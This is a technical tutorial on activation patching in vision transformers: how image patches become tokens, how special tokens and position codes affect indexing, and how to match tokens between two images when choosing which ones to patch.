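# Matching positions and choosing patch sets in vision transformer interventions

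## Patch tokens, special tokens and activation patching

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes the words in a sentence. Some vision transformers classify images. Others, called image encoders, produce general-purpose features for other programs or serve as the visual part of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two images, copies some of its internal numbers (its activations) from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on something in the copied numbers. Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, where lining up two inputs is fairly easy. Lining up two images is harder because of how the network stores an image.

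### From image to patch tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a standard transformer, the architecture behind language models, can classify images well if it receives them as a sequence. Their model cuts an image H pixels high and W pixels wide into squares of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² squares. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with squares of 16 × 16 pixels has 14 rows and 14 columns, so 196 squares. Each square is an image patch. (The name is unlucky, since activation patching has nothing to do with these squares. Saying "image patch" in full keeps the two apart.)

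An image patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 768 numbers. The model multiplies these numbers by a trained matrix, the same one for every image patch, to produce a vector called the patch token. This vector has 768 entries in ViT-Base and 1,024 in ViT-Large. The model keeps one patch token for each image patch and updates it at every layer, of which ViT-Base has 12.

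A transformer takes a sequence, so the grid of patches has to be flattened, usually row by row. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the index of the token at row r and column c as i = rW + c, where W now stands for the number of columns and counting starts at zero. On the 14 × 14 grid, the token at row 3 and column 5 has index 3 × 14 + 5 = 47. The token to its right has index 48, and the one below it has index 61. Tokens 13 and 14 are neighbours in the sequence, but 13 is at the right edge of the image and 14 is at the left.

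Each layer applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a small network (an MLP), which transforms each token separately. The layer adds the output of each step to the token's existing vector. In attention, trained matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. A ViT-Base layer runs twelve of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices.

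Attention spans the whole image from the first layer on, so a patch token soon contains information from other patches. After a few layers, "the token for the dog's ear" means only the token that started out from the ear's pixels. Copying that token also copies any information it has picked up from the rest of the image by that layer.

### Class tokens, registers and position codes

Dosovitskiy and colleagues put one extra vector, the class token (CLS), in front of the patch tokens. Its starting value is learned and is the same for every image, so it gains information about a particular image only through attention in the layers that follow. Their classifier uses only the final state of this token. With the class token included, the 224-pixel image makes 197 tokens.

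Many newer models use register tokens, which *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) defines as extra learned vectors that the model adds to the sequence after embedding the image patches and discards at the output. Registers give large models working space that they would otherwise take from patch tokens in plain background. The ViT-B/16 version of DINOv3, a widely used image encoder, has 201 tokens: 196 patch tokens, one class token and four registers (Im, Diem and Mandl, 2026, *REDI*).

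Extra tokens can cause indexing errors. Patch token 47 is in slot 48 of the sequence if only a class token precedes it, and in slot 52 if four registers do too. A script written for a model with only a class token and reused on DINOv3 will fetch patch token 43, four columns too far to the left, without raising an error. Grids also differ between models. According to the technical report *DINOv3* (2025), DINOv2 used patches 14 pixels square, while DINOv3 uses patches 16 pixels square. A 224-pixel image therefore has a 16 × 16 grid in DINOv2, where patch token 47 is the last one in the third row.

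*Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that attention treats its input as an unordered collection. The row-by-row order alone therefore doesn't give the model each token's position, and the model needs a separate signal for it. Two kinds of position code are widely used.

A learned position code is a table with one trained vector for each slot. The model adds the vector to the token once, before the first layer, and from then on the same numbers encode both content and position. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the table contains no two-dimensional structure when training begins, so the model has to learn all of it, including which slots are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found this learned structure in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, where a plot of the table showed the rows and columns of the grid.

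The other kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer and adds no vector to the token itself. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so the dot product of a query at position n and a key at position m depends on their positions only through the displacement n − m. For images, the common version rotates half of the pairs according to the token's column and the other half according to its row. DINOv2 uses a learned table, and DINOv3 uses RoPE.

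In a vision-language model, a trained module called the projector usually converts the vision transformer's output into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these visual tokens in one sequence with the question. The projector may merge tokens, as *ConvCue* (2026) notes, so their number can change. A few models, such as Llama-3.2-Vision, instead bring the image in through separate cross-attention layers, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed a dedicated interface to patch them.

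### Activation patching step by step

The standard example of activation patching uses text. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) give a model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then give it "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

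Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, carried this over to an image classifier, a ViT-B/32 that they had trained to count black shapes on an empty background. Their clean image shows a small square and a rectangle, and the model answers 2. The corrupted image lacks the rectangle, and the model answers 1. The experiment takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the clean image. The researcher saves the activations and notes the score.
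2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes the corrupted image, and the researcher notes the score again.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted image once more. At one chosen layer the researcher overwrites some tokens with the vectors saved from the clean run at the same layer, and the remaining layers compute as usual.

The score is normally a logit difference. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to a possible answer before it converts these numbers into probabilities. Huang and Chang subtract the logit for "1" from the logit for "2", so a positive score means the model gives "2" a higher probability than "1".

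To compare results across image pairs, researchers express the change as a share of the gap between clean and corrupted. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, use the usual formula:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −2 and the patched score is 1. Recovery is then (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The patched model answers "2" because its score is above zero, even though the patch has closed only half of the gap, so recovery measures something different from whether the answer changed. A recovery of 0 means that the patch left the corrupted score unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. Recovery can also fall outside this range, and a negative value means that the patch pushed the model further towards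 the corrupted answer. When Stöhr and colleagues patched single attention heads in the language-model part of Gemma3-4B, recovery ranged from −0.28 to 1.0.

Replacing a block's whole output, for all tokens, with its clean values should reproduce the clean score, which is the upper end of the scale. A lower score would indicate a bug in the code. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports this check for one block inside the image encoder of a multimodal model, where the patched score matched the clean score exactly in every run.

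The formula only makes sense if the clean and corrupted runs produce different outputs, so Stöhr and colleagues keep only pairs on which the unpatched model answers both images correctly. If the model fails on the clean image, there is no correct behaviour to restore, and if it fails on the corrupted image, it already gives the clean answer without patching.

How to corrupt the image is less settled. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* adds random noise to the visual tokens, which is practical because the image content doesn't move and every token has an obvious counterpart. But Zhang and Nanda found that in language models, noise and word-swapping can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high under noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into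 states that never occur on real input, and they recommend swapping words instead. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) built the visual equivalent of word-swapping, using pairs of real images that differ in one property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. With these pairs, the early and middle MLP layers of the vision-language models BLIP and LLaVA appeared important, while with noise only the last did. There is no known correct answer against which to check these results, and part of their case against noise is that earlier work on text had also found the middle layers important. The argument for realistic pairs still seems sound, but a puppy and a goat cover different patches, so tokens at the same position may not correspond.

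Patching can go in either direction. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, while noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these are different tests. Denoising tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the clean answer, and noising tests whether the clean answer depends on the activations that were replaced. The results can differ, for instance when several parts of the model hold the same information. Sufficiency also needs careful interpretation, because a clean activation from layer 8 includes everything that the earlier layers of the clean run contributed to it.

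Huang and Chang used both denoising and noising. For denoising, they copied the rectangle's tokens from the clean run into the corrupted run, where those squares are empty. For noising, they replaced the rectangle's tokens in the clean run with the empty squares' tokens from the corrupted run.

### Which token, and how many

Huang and Chang write the patching step as h(t, i) ← h(s, i), which replaces the target run's activation at position i with the source run's activation at position i. Using the same index i for both runs is a choice to match each token in the source run to the token at the same position in the target run.

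With text, researchers can write prompts so that their positions match. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) pairs sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a version that starts from 1701. Every sentence in the set has the same number of tokens, and the fifth word plays the same role in each. When lengths differ, the paper labels stretches of text by role, so that "Black Plague" in one sentence can be matched with "war" in another. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead excludes every pair of unequal length and finds the corrupted positions by comparing the two prompts token by token.

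Neither habit transfers well to photographs. At a fixed resolution, two images always have the same number of patch tokens, so a length check always passes, even though token 47 may cover an ear in one photograph and grass in the other. Comparing the images patch by patch doesn't help much either, because practically every patch differs between two separate photographs. In vision-language models, even the number of tokens can differ, because some of these models cut an image into a varying number of crops. Stöhr and colleagues had to switch that feature off in Gemma and InternVL and resize every image to 448 × 448 pixels.

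Two images with the same layout can still leave a choice of where to copy a patch token. In one dataset by Stöhr and colleagues, both images in a pair show a red and a blue shape of the same kind in the same two places, but the colours are swapped in the second image. Someone who wants to copy "the red dot" can send its tokens to the same positions in the target run, where the blue dot is, or to the red dot's positions on the other side, which is a different experiment. Stöhr and colleagues avoid the choice by replacing a head's output at all positions together, and Golovanevsky and colleagues avoid it by patching at the words of the question, which are the same in both runs. A researcher who wants to know what particular patch tokens do has to choose a matching map, the rule for which source token goes to which target position.

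The researcher must also decide how many positions to replace at once. The positions replaced together form the token set. Huang and Chang drew every shape to fit the grid, so their rectangle fills exactly three squares, and the natural set is those three tokens. Copying just one of them would put only a third of the rectangle into the corrupted run. Replacing every token in a layer restores the clean score by construction, so it doesn't show where in the image the information was. Objects in photographs rarely fit the grid so exactly. A dog may cover forty squares, a dozen of them partly grass, and the researcher has to decide whether to include those dozen in the set.

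## Matching tokens between two images

Matching tokens is easy when the clean and corrupted images are identical except for one edited region, because each patch token corresponds to the token at the same index in the other run. Researchers can often arrange this, and it is worth some effort because every method of matching tokens when content has moved introduces errors.

### Pairs in which nothing moves

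Huang and Chang's shape-counting images are pairs of this kind, with the rectangle either present or absent. Photographs need editing to make such pairs. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that receive visual tokens at deeper layers as well as at the input, takes 64 photographs with two non-overlapping objects in each and fits them onto a grey canvas of 384 × 384 pixels. It then recolours one object at a time without moving either, which gives 128 edits.

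Golovanevsky and colleagues also tried inpainting, in which an image generator repaints part of a photograph. They used Stable Diffusion to turn, for example, a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The patching results for BLIP closely resembled those from their pairs of real photographs. The generator sometimes adds artefacts, such as extra fingers on a hand, and the model may respond to those instead of the intended change. Inpainting can also slightly alter pixels outside the marked region, which can be corrected by pasting the original pixels back there. Researchers can check this by subtracting one preprocessed image from the other, since the difference should be exactly zero outside the edited region.

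Both images must go through the same resizing and cropping. With 16-pixel patches, a crop that starts 8 pixels further right shifts the scene by half a patch, so no patch token has an exact counterpart. Any mask drawn on the original photograph must go through the same steps. Suppose a classifier's preprocessing shrinks a 640 × 480 photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224 × 224. A point 210 pixels from the left and 160 from the top of the original ends up in row 4, column 3 of the 14 × 14 grid, counting from zero. Dividing the original coordinates by 16 would put it in row 10, column 13.

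If the number of visual tokens depends on image size, the two images also need the same dimensions. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a 768 × 768 canvas for both images of each pair in a patching experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so the two runs have the same length and the prompt ends at the same position. The experiment replaces only the final prompt token, so the lengths must be equal but individual visual tokens don't have to match.

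Researchers who use synthetic images can place objects to fit the patch grid. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers that judge whether two coloured shapes are the same. Each shape lies inside a single patch in models with 32-pixel patches, and inside a 2 × 2 block of patches in models with 16-pixel or 14-pixel patches. Each shape is slightly smaller than the space reserved for it (about 28 pixels in a 32-pixel square), so it can shift a little without extending into other patches. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), a study of vision-language models, also gives each object four patches.

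An earlier study by some of the same authors shows how much the alignment helps. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) placed 64-pixel objects at random on a 224-pixel background. The grid didn't matter for their purpose, which was to measure accuracy. But with 16-pixel patches, a 64-pixel square at a random position usually touches 5 × 5 image patches and fully covers only 3 × 3. Anyone patching "the object" in those images would have to decide whether to patch 9 tokens, 25, or some number in between.

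### From a pixel mask to an object mask

That choice needs a rule for turning a pixel mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object, into an object mask. Let *a* be the share of an image patch's pixels that lie on the object. The patch counts as part of the object if *a* > 0 (any overlap), if *a* > 0.5 (majority) or only if *a* = 1 (full containment). The rules can give very different token sets. Take a square object of 40 × 40 pixels whose top left corner is 6 pixels in from the left and top edges of an image patch, with 16-pixel patches:

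| Rule | Patch tokens in the set | Share of the object's pixels covered | Background pixels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 9 | 100% | 31% |
| Majority | 8 | 94% | 27% |
| Full containment | 1 | 16% | 0% |

For edits in place, any overlap is the safest rule if the researcher applies it to all the edited pixels, including shadows and reflections that changed with the object. Every patch with a changed pixel starts as a different token in the two runs, so leaving one out leaves part of the corrupted image in place. Full containment keeps background pixels out of the set, but attention still mixes background information into the selected tokens within a few layers. Full containment and the majority rule also fail on thin objects. An upright lamp post 6 pixels wide never fills half of a 16-pixel patch, so both rules return an empty set.

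Many studies start from a bounding box instead of an outline. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, the recolouring follows one mask while the selected visual tokens follow the object's box, which can include some of the surroundings. That is a defensible choice, but an effect found this way belongs to the box and not strictly to the object. (How results change as the set grows is a separate matter, taken up under object regions.)

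Token merging changes the grid. If a vision-language model merges each 2 × 2 block of patch tokens into one visual token, a 14 × 14 grid becomes 7 × 7, and the patch at row r and column c ends up in merged row ⌊r/2⌋ and merged column ⌊c/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. An object that exactly fills the four image patches in rows 5–6 and columns 3–4 is then spread over four visual tokens (15, 16, 22 and 23), each three-quarters background. If the same object is in columns 8–9, it occupies only two visual tokens (18 and 25), each half background. An object aligned to the image patches can therefore be misaligned with the visual tokens, so for models that merge, the synthetic objects should start on even rows and columns.

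Other models cut a large image into tiles and run the vision transformer on each tile separately, often along with a shrunken copy of the whole image. Row and column numbers then restart in every tile. With n tokens per tile and no separators, the token at row r and column c of tile k has index kn + rW + c, counting tiles from zero. An object on a tile boundary is split between two tiles and also appears in the shrunken copy. Replacing its tokens only in the tiles leaves the smaller picture of the object in the input.

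### A worked example with a moved object

Suppose the source image shows a 2 × 2 object in rows 5–6 and columns 3–4 of the 14 × 14 grid. In the target image, the same object is in rows 5–6 and columns 8–9, and the two backgrounds are otherwise identical. The model reports whether the object is on the left or the right. With i = 14r + c, the object's tokens are:

| | Patch tokens | Slots with a class token in front | Slots with a class token and four registers in front |
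|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the source run | 73, 74, 87, 88 | 74, 75, 88, 89 | 78, 79, 92, 93 |
| Object in the target run | 78, 79, 92, 93 | 79, 80, 93, 94 | 83, 84, 97, 98 |

The object moves by five columns, and DINOv3's class token and four registers also shift every slot by five. A researcher who forgets this token offset and writes to slots 78, 79, 92 and 93 to reach the object in the target run overwrites columns 3–4 instead. The object occupied those cells in the source image, so the mistake produces a plausible result.

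Copying the source object by equal index replaces tokens 73, 74, 87 and 88 of the target run with tokens 73, 74, 87 and 88 of the source run. This adds an object on the left but leaves the target's own object on the right, so the target run now contains two copies, which neither image shows. A logit difference halfway between "left" and "right" may then only mean that the model has received evidence for both answers.

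To move the object, the researcher must also replace the tokens in the cells it should vacate, which are 78, 79, 92 and 93. The source run has background at these positions, so copying its tokens to the same indices removes the object on the right. The full set then has eight tokens, the union of the object's positions in the two images. Each half can also be a separate experiment, since patching only the first four tokens adds an object and patching only the other four deletes one.

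Replacing all eight tokens before the first layer checks the indexing. The two runs differ only in these tokens at that point, so the patched run must reproduce the source run exactly, with a recovery of 1. A lower recovery points to an indexing error. In later layers, recovery can fall below 1 even when the indexing is correct, because attention has spread information about the object's position to tokens outside the set. The filler tokens aren't neutral in those layers, because they carry traces of the source image, and a plain background patch may be one of the high-norm tokens that hold image-wide information.

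Another way to copy the object is to add 5 to each source index, so that source token 73 goes to target position 78 and the source object replaces the target object where it stands. This leaves one object and no cells to fill. If the source shows a red object and the target a blue one, the equal-index swap of eight tokens tests what the model uses to tell where an object is and what it looks like, both at once. The shifted copy instead tests whether the model can still use the colour stored in an object's tokens at another position. Those tokens may also carry traces of their old position, which the next section covers.

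### Maps from known geometry

Adding 5 to the index is a simple case of a map derived from known geometry. If a researcher shifts a whole image by a whole number of patches, the source token at (r, c) matches the target token at (r + Δr, c + Δc), and the matched patches contain exactly the same pixels. Researchers can use such a map to test whether the model handles the same content in the same way wherever it appears. The match is incomplete, because shifting the image five columns to the right pushes five source columns out of the image and leaves five target columns, 70 of the 196 cells, with no counterpart in the source.

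After a shift of 1.5 patches, the patches in the two images no longer match one to one. A 2 × 2 object from columns 3–4 now covers half of column 4, all of column 5 and half of column 6, so it touches six patches, none of which contains the same pixels as any source patch. Rounding to the nearest patch introduces an error of half a patch everywhere.

A matrix can describe fractional overlap exactly. To train multimodal models on several views of a scene, *From Correspondence to Actions* (2026) uses depth maps and camera positions to compute a matrix whose entry S[i, j] is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which patch i in one view corresponds to patch j in the other. For the 1.5-patch shift, a matrix based on overlap would have two entries of 0.5 in each row, except near the image border. Averaging the two matching tokens creates a vector that neither run produced, so a whole-patch shift is better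 when the researcher controls the images.

Mirroring is the other common geometric map. On the 14 × 14 grid, it sends column c to column 13 − c, so the object in columns 3–4 lands in columns 9–10, one column away from the object in the target image above. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* warns that mirroring a photograph doesn't necessarily put one object where the other one was. Mirroring also reverses the pixels inside each patch.

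We can estimate how much that reversal matters from measurements in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (Wang, 2026), which compares the features of a point in a photograph with those of the same point in the mirrored photograph. For the final patch tokens of DINOv2-Large, the published figures correspond to a median cosine similarity of about 0.90, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Matched tokens in a mirrored pair are therefore similar but not interchangeable, and some of a patch's effect may come from the reversal itself.

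Geometric matching can also be done at a coarser scale. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes an image of two coloured squares and replaces the left and right strips of visual tokens with strips from a counterfactual image. The model's answer changes from the red square to the blue one, as expected if the strips carry information about left-right order. The study also patches the squares' tokens alone, and concludes that the order information is spread across background tokens too. Matching only object to object would therefore miss the information in the background, even if it matched the squares accurately.

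### Maps from object roles

A researcher can match tokens between two separate photographs by role, even though no formula maps positions in one to positions in the other. With an object mask for the dog in each image, the researcher can copy the dog's tokens from one image onto the dog's tokens in the other. This tests whether those tokens carry the information the model's answer depends on, regardless of where the dog is.

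The two dogs will rarely cover the same number of patches, so the map needs a second rule for patches inside the object. One option is to match relative positions in the two bounding boxes. If the source box is w_s columns wide and the target box is w_t columns wide, the target column at offset k from the left edge of its box takes its token from source offset ⌊(k + 0.5) · w_s / w_t⌋. With a source object three columns wide and a target object two columns wide, target offsets 0 and 1 take source offsets 0 and 2, and the middle source column is unused. Another option is to average all the source object's tokens and write the mean into every target position, which avoids pairing the wrong parts but discards the differences between the source tokens.

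The bounding-box rule assumes that the two objects have the same pose. If one dog faces left and the other right, the rule copies the head onto the tail. Wang tested a similar rule on SPair-71k, a dataset of photograph pairs with matching points marked by hand, using points that have a mirror-image partner, such as a left and a right eye. Choosing whichever of the two was closer in horizontal position within the box gave the correct part in 70% of 28,978 cases, where guessing would give 50%. Occlusion is an even harder problem. If a sofa hides the target dog's legs, the source dog's legs have no matching patches in the target, and stretching the box hides this mismatch without fixing it.

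Research on text has faced a version of this problem. Haklay and colleagues distinguish full alignment, where every sentence comes from one template, from partial alignment, where only certain roles correspond. In one well-studied set of sentences, earlier researchers identified by hand five single-token roles that recur in every template. Object masks provide partial alignment for images. Haklay and colleagues' method also handles stretches of unequal length, but it doesn't solve the copying problem, because it never has to copy anything from a two-token stretch into a one-token stretch. It scores every connection between tokens within its own sentence, then adds up the scores over each labelled stretch.

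An image study could use this method by measuring each patch token's effect in image pairs edited in place, labeling the tokens "head", "body" or "background", and combining the scores across photographs, without copying between different layouts. Adding scores can hide effects, because positive and negative ones cancel. When Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small with and without cancellation across positions, 17% of the top 1% differed, compared with 4% in a control.

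### Moving a colour from one object to another

Lepori and colleagues provide the clearest example of matching by role across positions. They fine-tuned several image classifiers, mainly a ViT-B/16 from CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), to answer "same" or "different" for two shapes. In one version of the test, the target image contains two objects that differ only in colour, so the model answers "different". The source image contains an object with the colour that would make them the same, possibly at another position. The intervention copies the colour from that object's tokens into the tokens of one target object. If this works, the model switches to "same". The model also answered "different" for the source image, so transferring that answer would not cause the switch.

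Lepori and colleagues replaced only part of each token. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the token vector and which of the rotated dimensions to swap. In the early layers of the CLIP model, they found separate sets of dimensions for colour and shape, and could change one property without disturbing the other.

Each object covered four patch tokens, so the researchers also had to match tokens within the objects. During training they shuffled the four source tokens at random, so the top right corner of the target object could receive information from the bottom left corner of the source object. The search could then succeed only by finding colour information present in all four tokens. In the final test they matched each token to the one in the same corner. As a control, they took the tokens from the wrong object in the source image, and success was no better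 than chance.

From layer 5 on, the intervention performed at or below chance, even with the right object. Lepori and colleagues observed that object tokens mostly attend to tokens of their own object in the early layers, then to the other object, and after layer 6 almost entirely to the background. The comparison seems to have moved to other tokens by that depth. A role match that fails in a late layer is therefore weak evidence against the map, and researchers should try the same map in earlier layers before rejecting it.

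The method worked about as well on DINOv2 and less well on the other models, including DINO and a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The images also made matching by role easier, because the objects were of equal size, aligned to the grid, and on a white background. The result shows that a property can be moved between positions when a search has found the dimensions that hold it, but not whether copying entire tokens between two dogs in different photographs would work.

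### Forward and backward warping

When size or viewpoint changes between the two images, either forward or backward warping can map the tokens. Forward warping calculates where each source token lands in the target image and writes it there. Backward warping calculates where the content at each target position came from and copies in the nearest source token. For a shift by a whole number of patches, both methods give the same result except in cells at the border.

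Forward and backward warping give different results when the scale changes. If a 2 × 2 object in the source appears as a 4 × 4 object in the target, forward warping fills four of the sixteen cells and leaves twelve without a match. Backward warping fills all sixteen by using each source token four times. When a 4 × 4 object shrinks to 2 × 2, forward warping sends four tokens to each cell and needs a rule for which one to keep, while backward warping uses only four of the sixteen source tokens.

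Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Token Warping Helps MLLMs Look from Nearby Viewpoints*, compared the two directions as ways to help the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL answer questions about how a scene would look from a slightly different camera position. They calculated the map from depth and camera data. On left-right questions about labelled points, with only 5–15% overlap between the views and exact depth, the model answered correctly 60% of the time with forward warping and 75% with backward warping. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the holes and irregular spacing that forward warping leaves, which were absent from the model's training. They also tried cutting a fresh patch around each calculated point instead of fetching the nearest existing token. Accuracy with this method was 78% in the same setting but no better overall.

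In activation patching, a target cell that receives no source token keeps the target run's own token. Forward warping of the enlarged object would therefore produce a mixture of four source tokens and twelve target tokens, which is the two-copies problem within a single object. This is another reason to use backward warping by default, although the four identical copies of each token are unusual input for the model.

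Small errors in the map may be tolerable. When Lee and colleagues fetched patches from slightly wrong places, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed until the largest displacement reached about 19 pixels. This suggests that rounding by half a patch does little harm, but accuracy is less sensitive than a logit difference, which can change considerably before the answer does. The questions in their benchmark also cover only areas visible in both views. For a surface that the source camera couldn't see, backward warping still fetches a token, but the wrong one. A map for patching therefore needs a "no match" option, with the affected cells left out of the token set or filled deliberately.

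### Nearest match in feature space

A researcher without masks or depth data can match tokens by their features, pairing each target token with the source token that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The underlying task, which computer vision researchers call semantic correspondence, is to find the point in one photograph that corresponds to a given point in another, such as the left front paw of two different dogs. Vision transformer features do this well enough to be useful, but the matches need checking.

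The usual score counts a match as correct if it falls within a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box from the correct point. For an object ten patches long, that is one patch. Wang reports a score of 57% for DINOv2-Large on SPair-71k. About a third of DINOv2's errors were left-right swaps. When Wang limited the candidates to the correct part and its mirror-image counterpart, matching with DINOv2 features was correct in 59% of cases, compared with 70% for matching by relative position in the box and 50%, the same as guessing, for CLIP features.

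When the correct part was on the opposite side of the object from the source part and the wrong part was on the same side, DINOv2 chose correctly only 34% of the time. A score below 50% means that its features tended to match by position. In a patching experiment, a map like this would tend to pair tokens at equal positions in just those cases where the researcher wanted to avoid doing so. MARCO, a version of DINOv2 adapted for matching, scored 85% on the same cases. Most of that gain came from an added module that increases the resolution, since MARCO's transformer tokens alone scored 36%.

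When the top-ranked match is wrong, the right one is often just below it. Jiang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Preserve, Then Resolve*, tested DINOv3 on 1,500 pairs of images that show an object from different angles. They accepted a match between two patches only if each was among the other's K nearest neighbours. Raising K from 1 to 5 increased the share of patches with at least one geometrically correct match by 44.5 percentage points for small changes of viewpoint and by 32 for large ones. Layer 19 of 24 gave better matches than the last layer, especially when the viewpoint changed a lot. Jiang and colleagues keep several candidates and use the geometry of the whole scene to choose among them, which works for two views of one rigid object but helps less with images of two different dogs.

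Repeated content is a particular problem when matching tokens by their features. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier on a model's activations, to detect whether two patch tokens belong to the same object. They applied it to DINOv2-Large on an image with two identical red cars. In the middle layers the probe could distinguish the cars, but by the final layer it often assigned patches from both to one object. Matching late-layer features could therefore pair a wheel on one car with a wheel on the other. Patches of grass or brick provide even less information for matching.

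Several techniques from computer vision reduce these errors:

- *Shape-of-You* (2026) restricts matching to object masks, which rules out matches between object and background.
- *Do It Yourself* (2025) keeps only matches that survive a check for consistency in both directions, and uses a rough spherical model of the object to reject confusions between symmetric or repeated parts. It still fails on some upside-down objects.
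- *PnP-Transformer* (2026), which estimates the position and orientation of objects, adds a "no match" column to its table of possible matches and predicts an offset within the patch. These address occlusion and fractional shifts.

Activation patching has a further difficulty that better matching doesn't remove. If the researcher matches tokens by the same activations that the patch will replace, the map always selects the source token most similar to the one being overwritten. Each replacement then changes the activation's direction as little as possible, so a weak effect may reflect only the choice of map. Matching on features from a different layer or a separate model is safer. A separate model may also match better. *Spec²R* (2026) reports that two classifiers trained on labels, DeiT-III and FlexiViT, match parts less well than DINO, even after fine-tuning that improved them. If a separate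 model is used, the two models' patch grids have to match. When Li and colleagues compared several encoders, they resized the inputs so that every model divided the image into the same patches.

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used feature matching to choose positions for activation patching. Anyone who tries it should first test the matching on image pairs whose correct matches are known, such as an image and a copy shifted by a whole number of patches.

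### Replacing every visual token

The last option is to replace all the visual tokens, which requires no map between the images. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaces the target image's complete sequence of visual tokens with another image's at a chosen layer of a vision-language model, and leaves the text tokens alone. This shows at which layers the model still uses the visual tokens for its answer. Shifts, occlusion, repeated texture and changes of scale cause no problems, because none of the target image's visual tokens remain to conflict with the new ones. However, the text tokens keep any information they took from the target image in earlier layers.

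Replacing everything can't show where in the image the information is, but some questions about location can be answered using the text tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) swaps activations at the words that name the objects, so it doesn't need to match positions across the image grid. In an example with two objects on a blank background, swapping activations at these words and their immediate neighbours changed the model's judgement of the objects' positions most, while swapping all the other tokens had the smallest effect.

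## Position information inside a patched token

A patch can give a misleading result even when the matching map pairs the right tokens. If a researcher copies the vector for a dog's ear from the left of one photograph to the right of another, the vector may still encode that the ear was on the left. How much position information it carries, and whether later layers replace it, depends on the model's position encoding, its training and the layer being patched.

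### Learned position vectors stay in the token

In a model with a learned position code, the patch token that enters the first layer is x_i = e_i + p_i. The vector e_i comes from the pixels, and p_i is the trained vector for position i. After this addition the slot number has no effect of its own, since neither attention nor the MLP depends on it. If a researcher exchanges two complete patch tokens within one run, at any layer, the final class token stays the same apart from rounding. Li and colleagues prove a closely related fact: if two patches have identical pixels and identical position codes, their attention outputs are identical too. (Slot order does matter in encoders that restrict attention to windows, and wherever a projector merges neighbouring tokens.)

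The target index therefore determines which token a copy overwrites, but not where the new content appears to be. In the worked example, the moved object occupies source tokens 73, 74, 87 and 88 in columns 3–4. Suppose a researcher copies these tokens over the target object's tokens 78, 79, 92 and 93 in columns 8–9, before the first layer. The copied tokens still contain the position vectors for columns 3–4, and so do the target run's own background tokens in those columns. The network therefore receives two tokens for each of four cells on the left and none for four cells on the right. If it outputs "left", the indexing was correct and the position vectors explain the output.

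Before the first layer, the researcher can correct the position exactly, either by copying e_73 instead of x_73 or by writing x_73 − p_73 + p_78 into slot 78. This subtraction isn't possible in later layers, because the network has already processed content and position together.

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) looked for position information in four ViT-B models with learned position codes. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Between 18 and 24 of the 3,840 features in each model responded to position, most of them to a band of one or two rows or columns. They then trained a probe to name a token's exact position among the 196 cells. In one image classifier, setting the position features to zero at the input to block 2 (counting from 0) cut the probe's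 accuracy from almost 100% to 23%, and no later layer restored it. But when they added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, accuracy recovered to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model. Editing these features therefore doesn't remove all of the old position information from a copied token.

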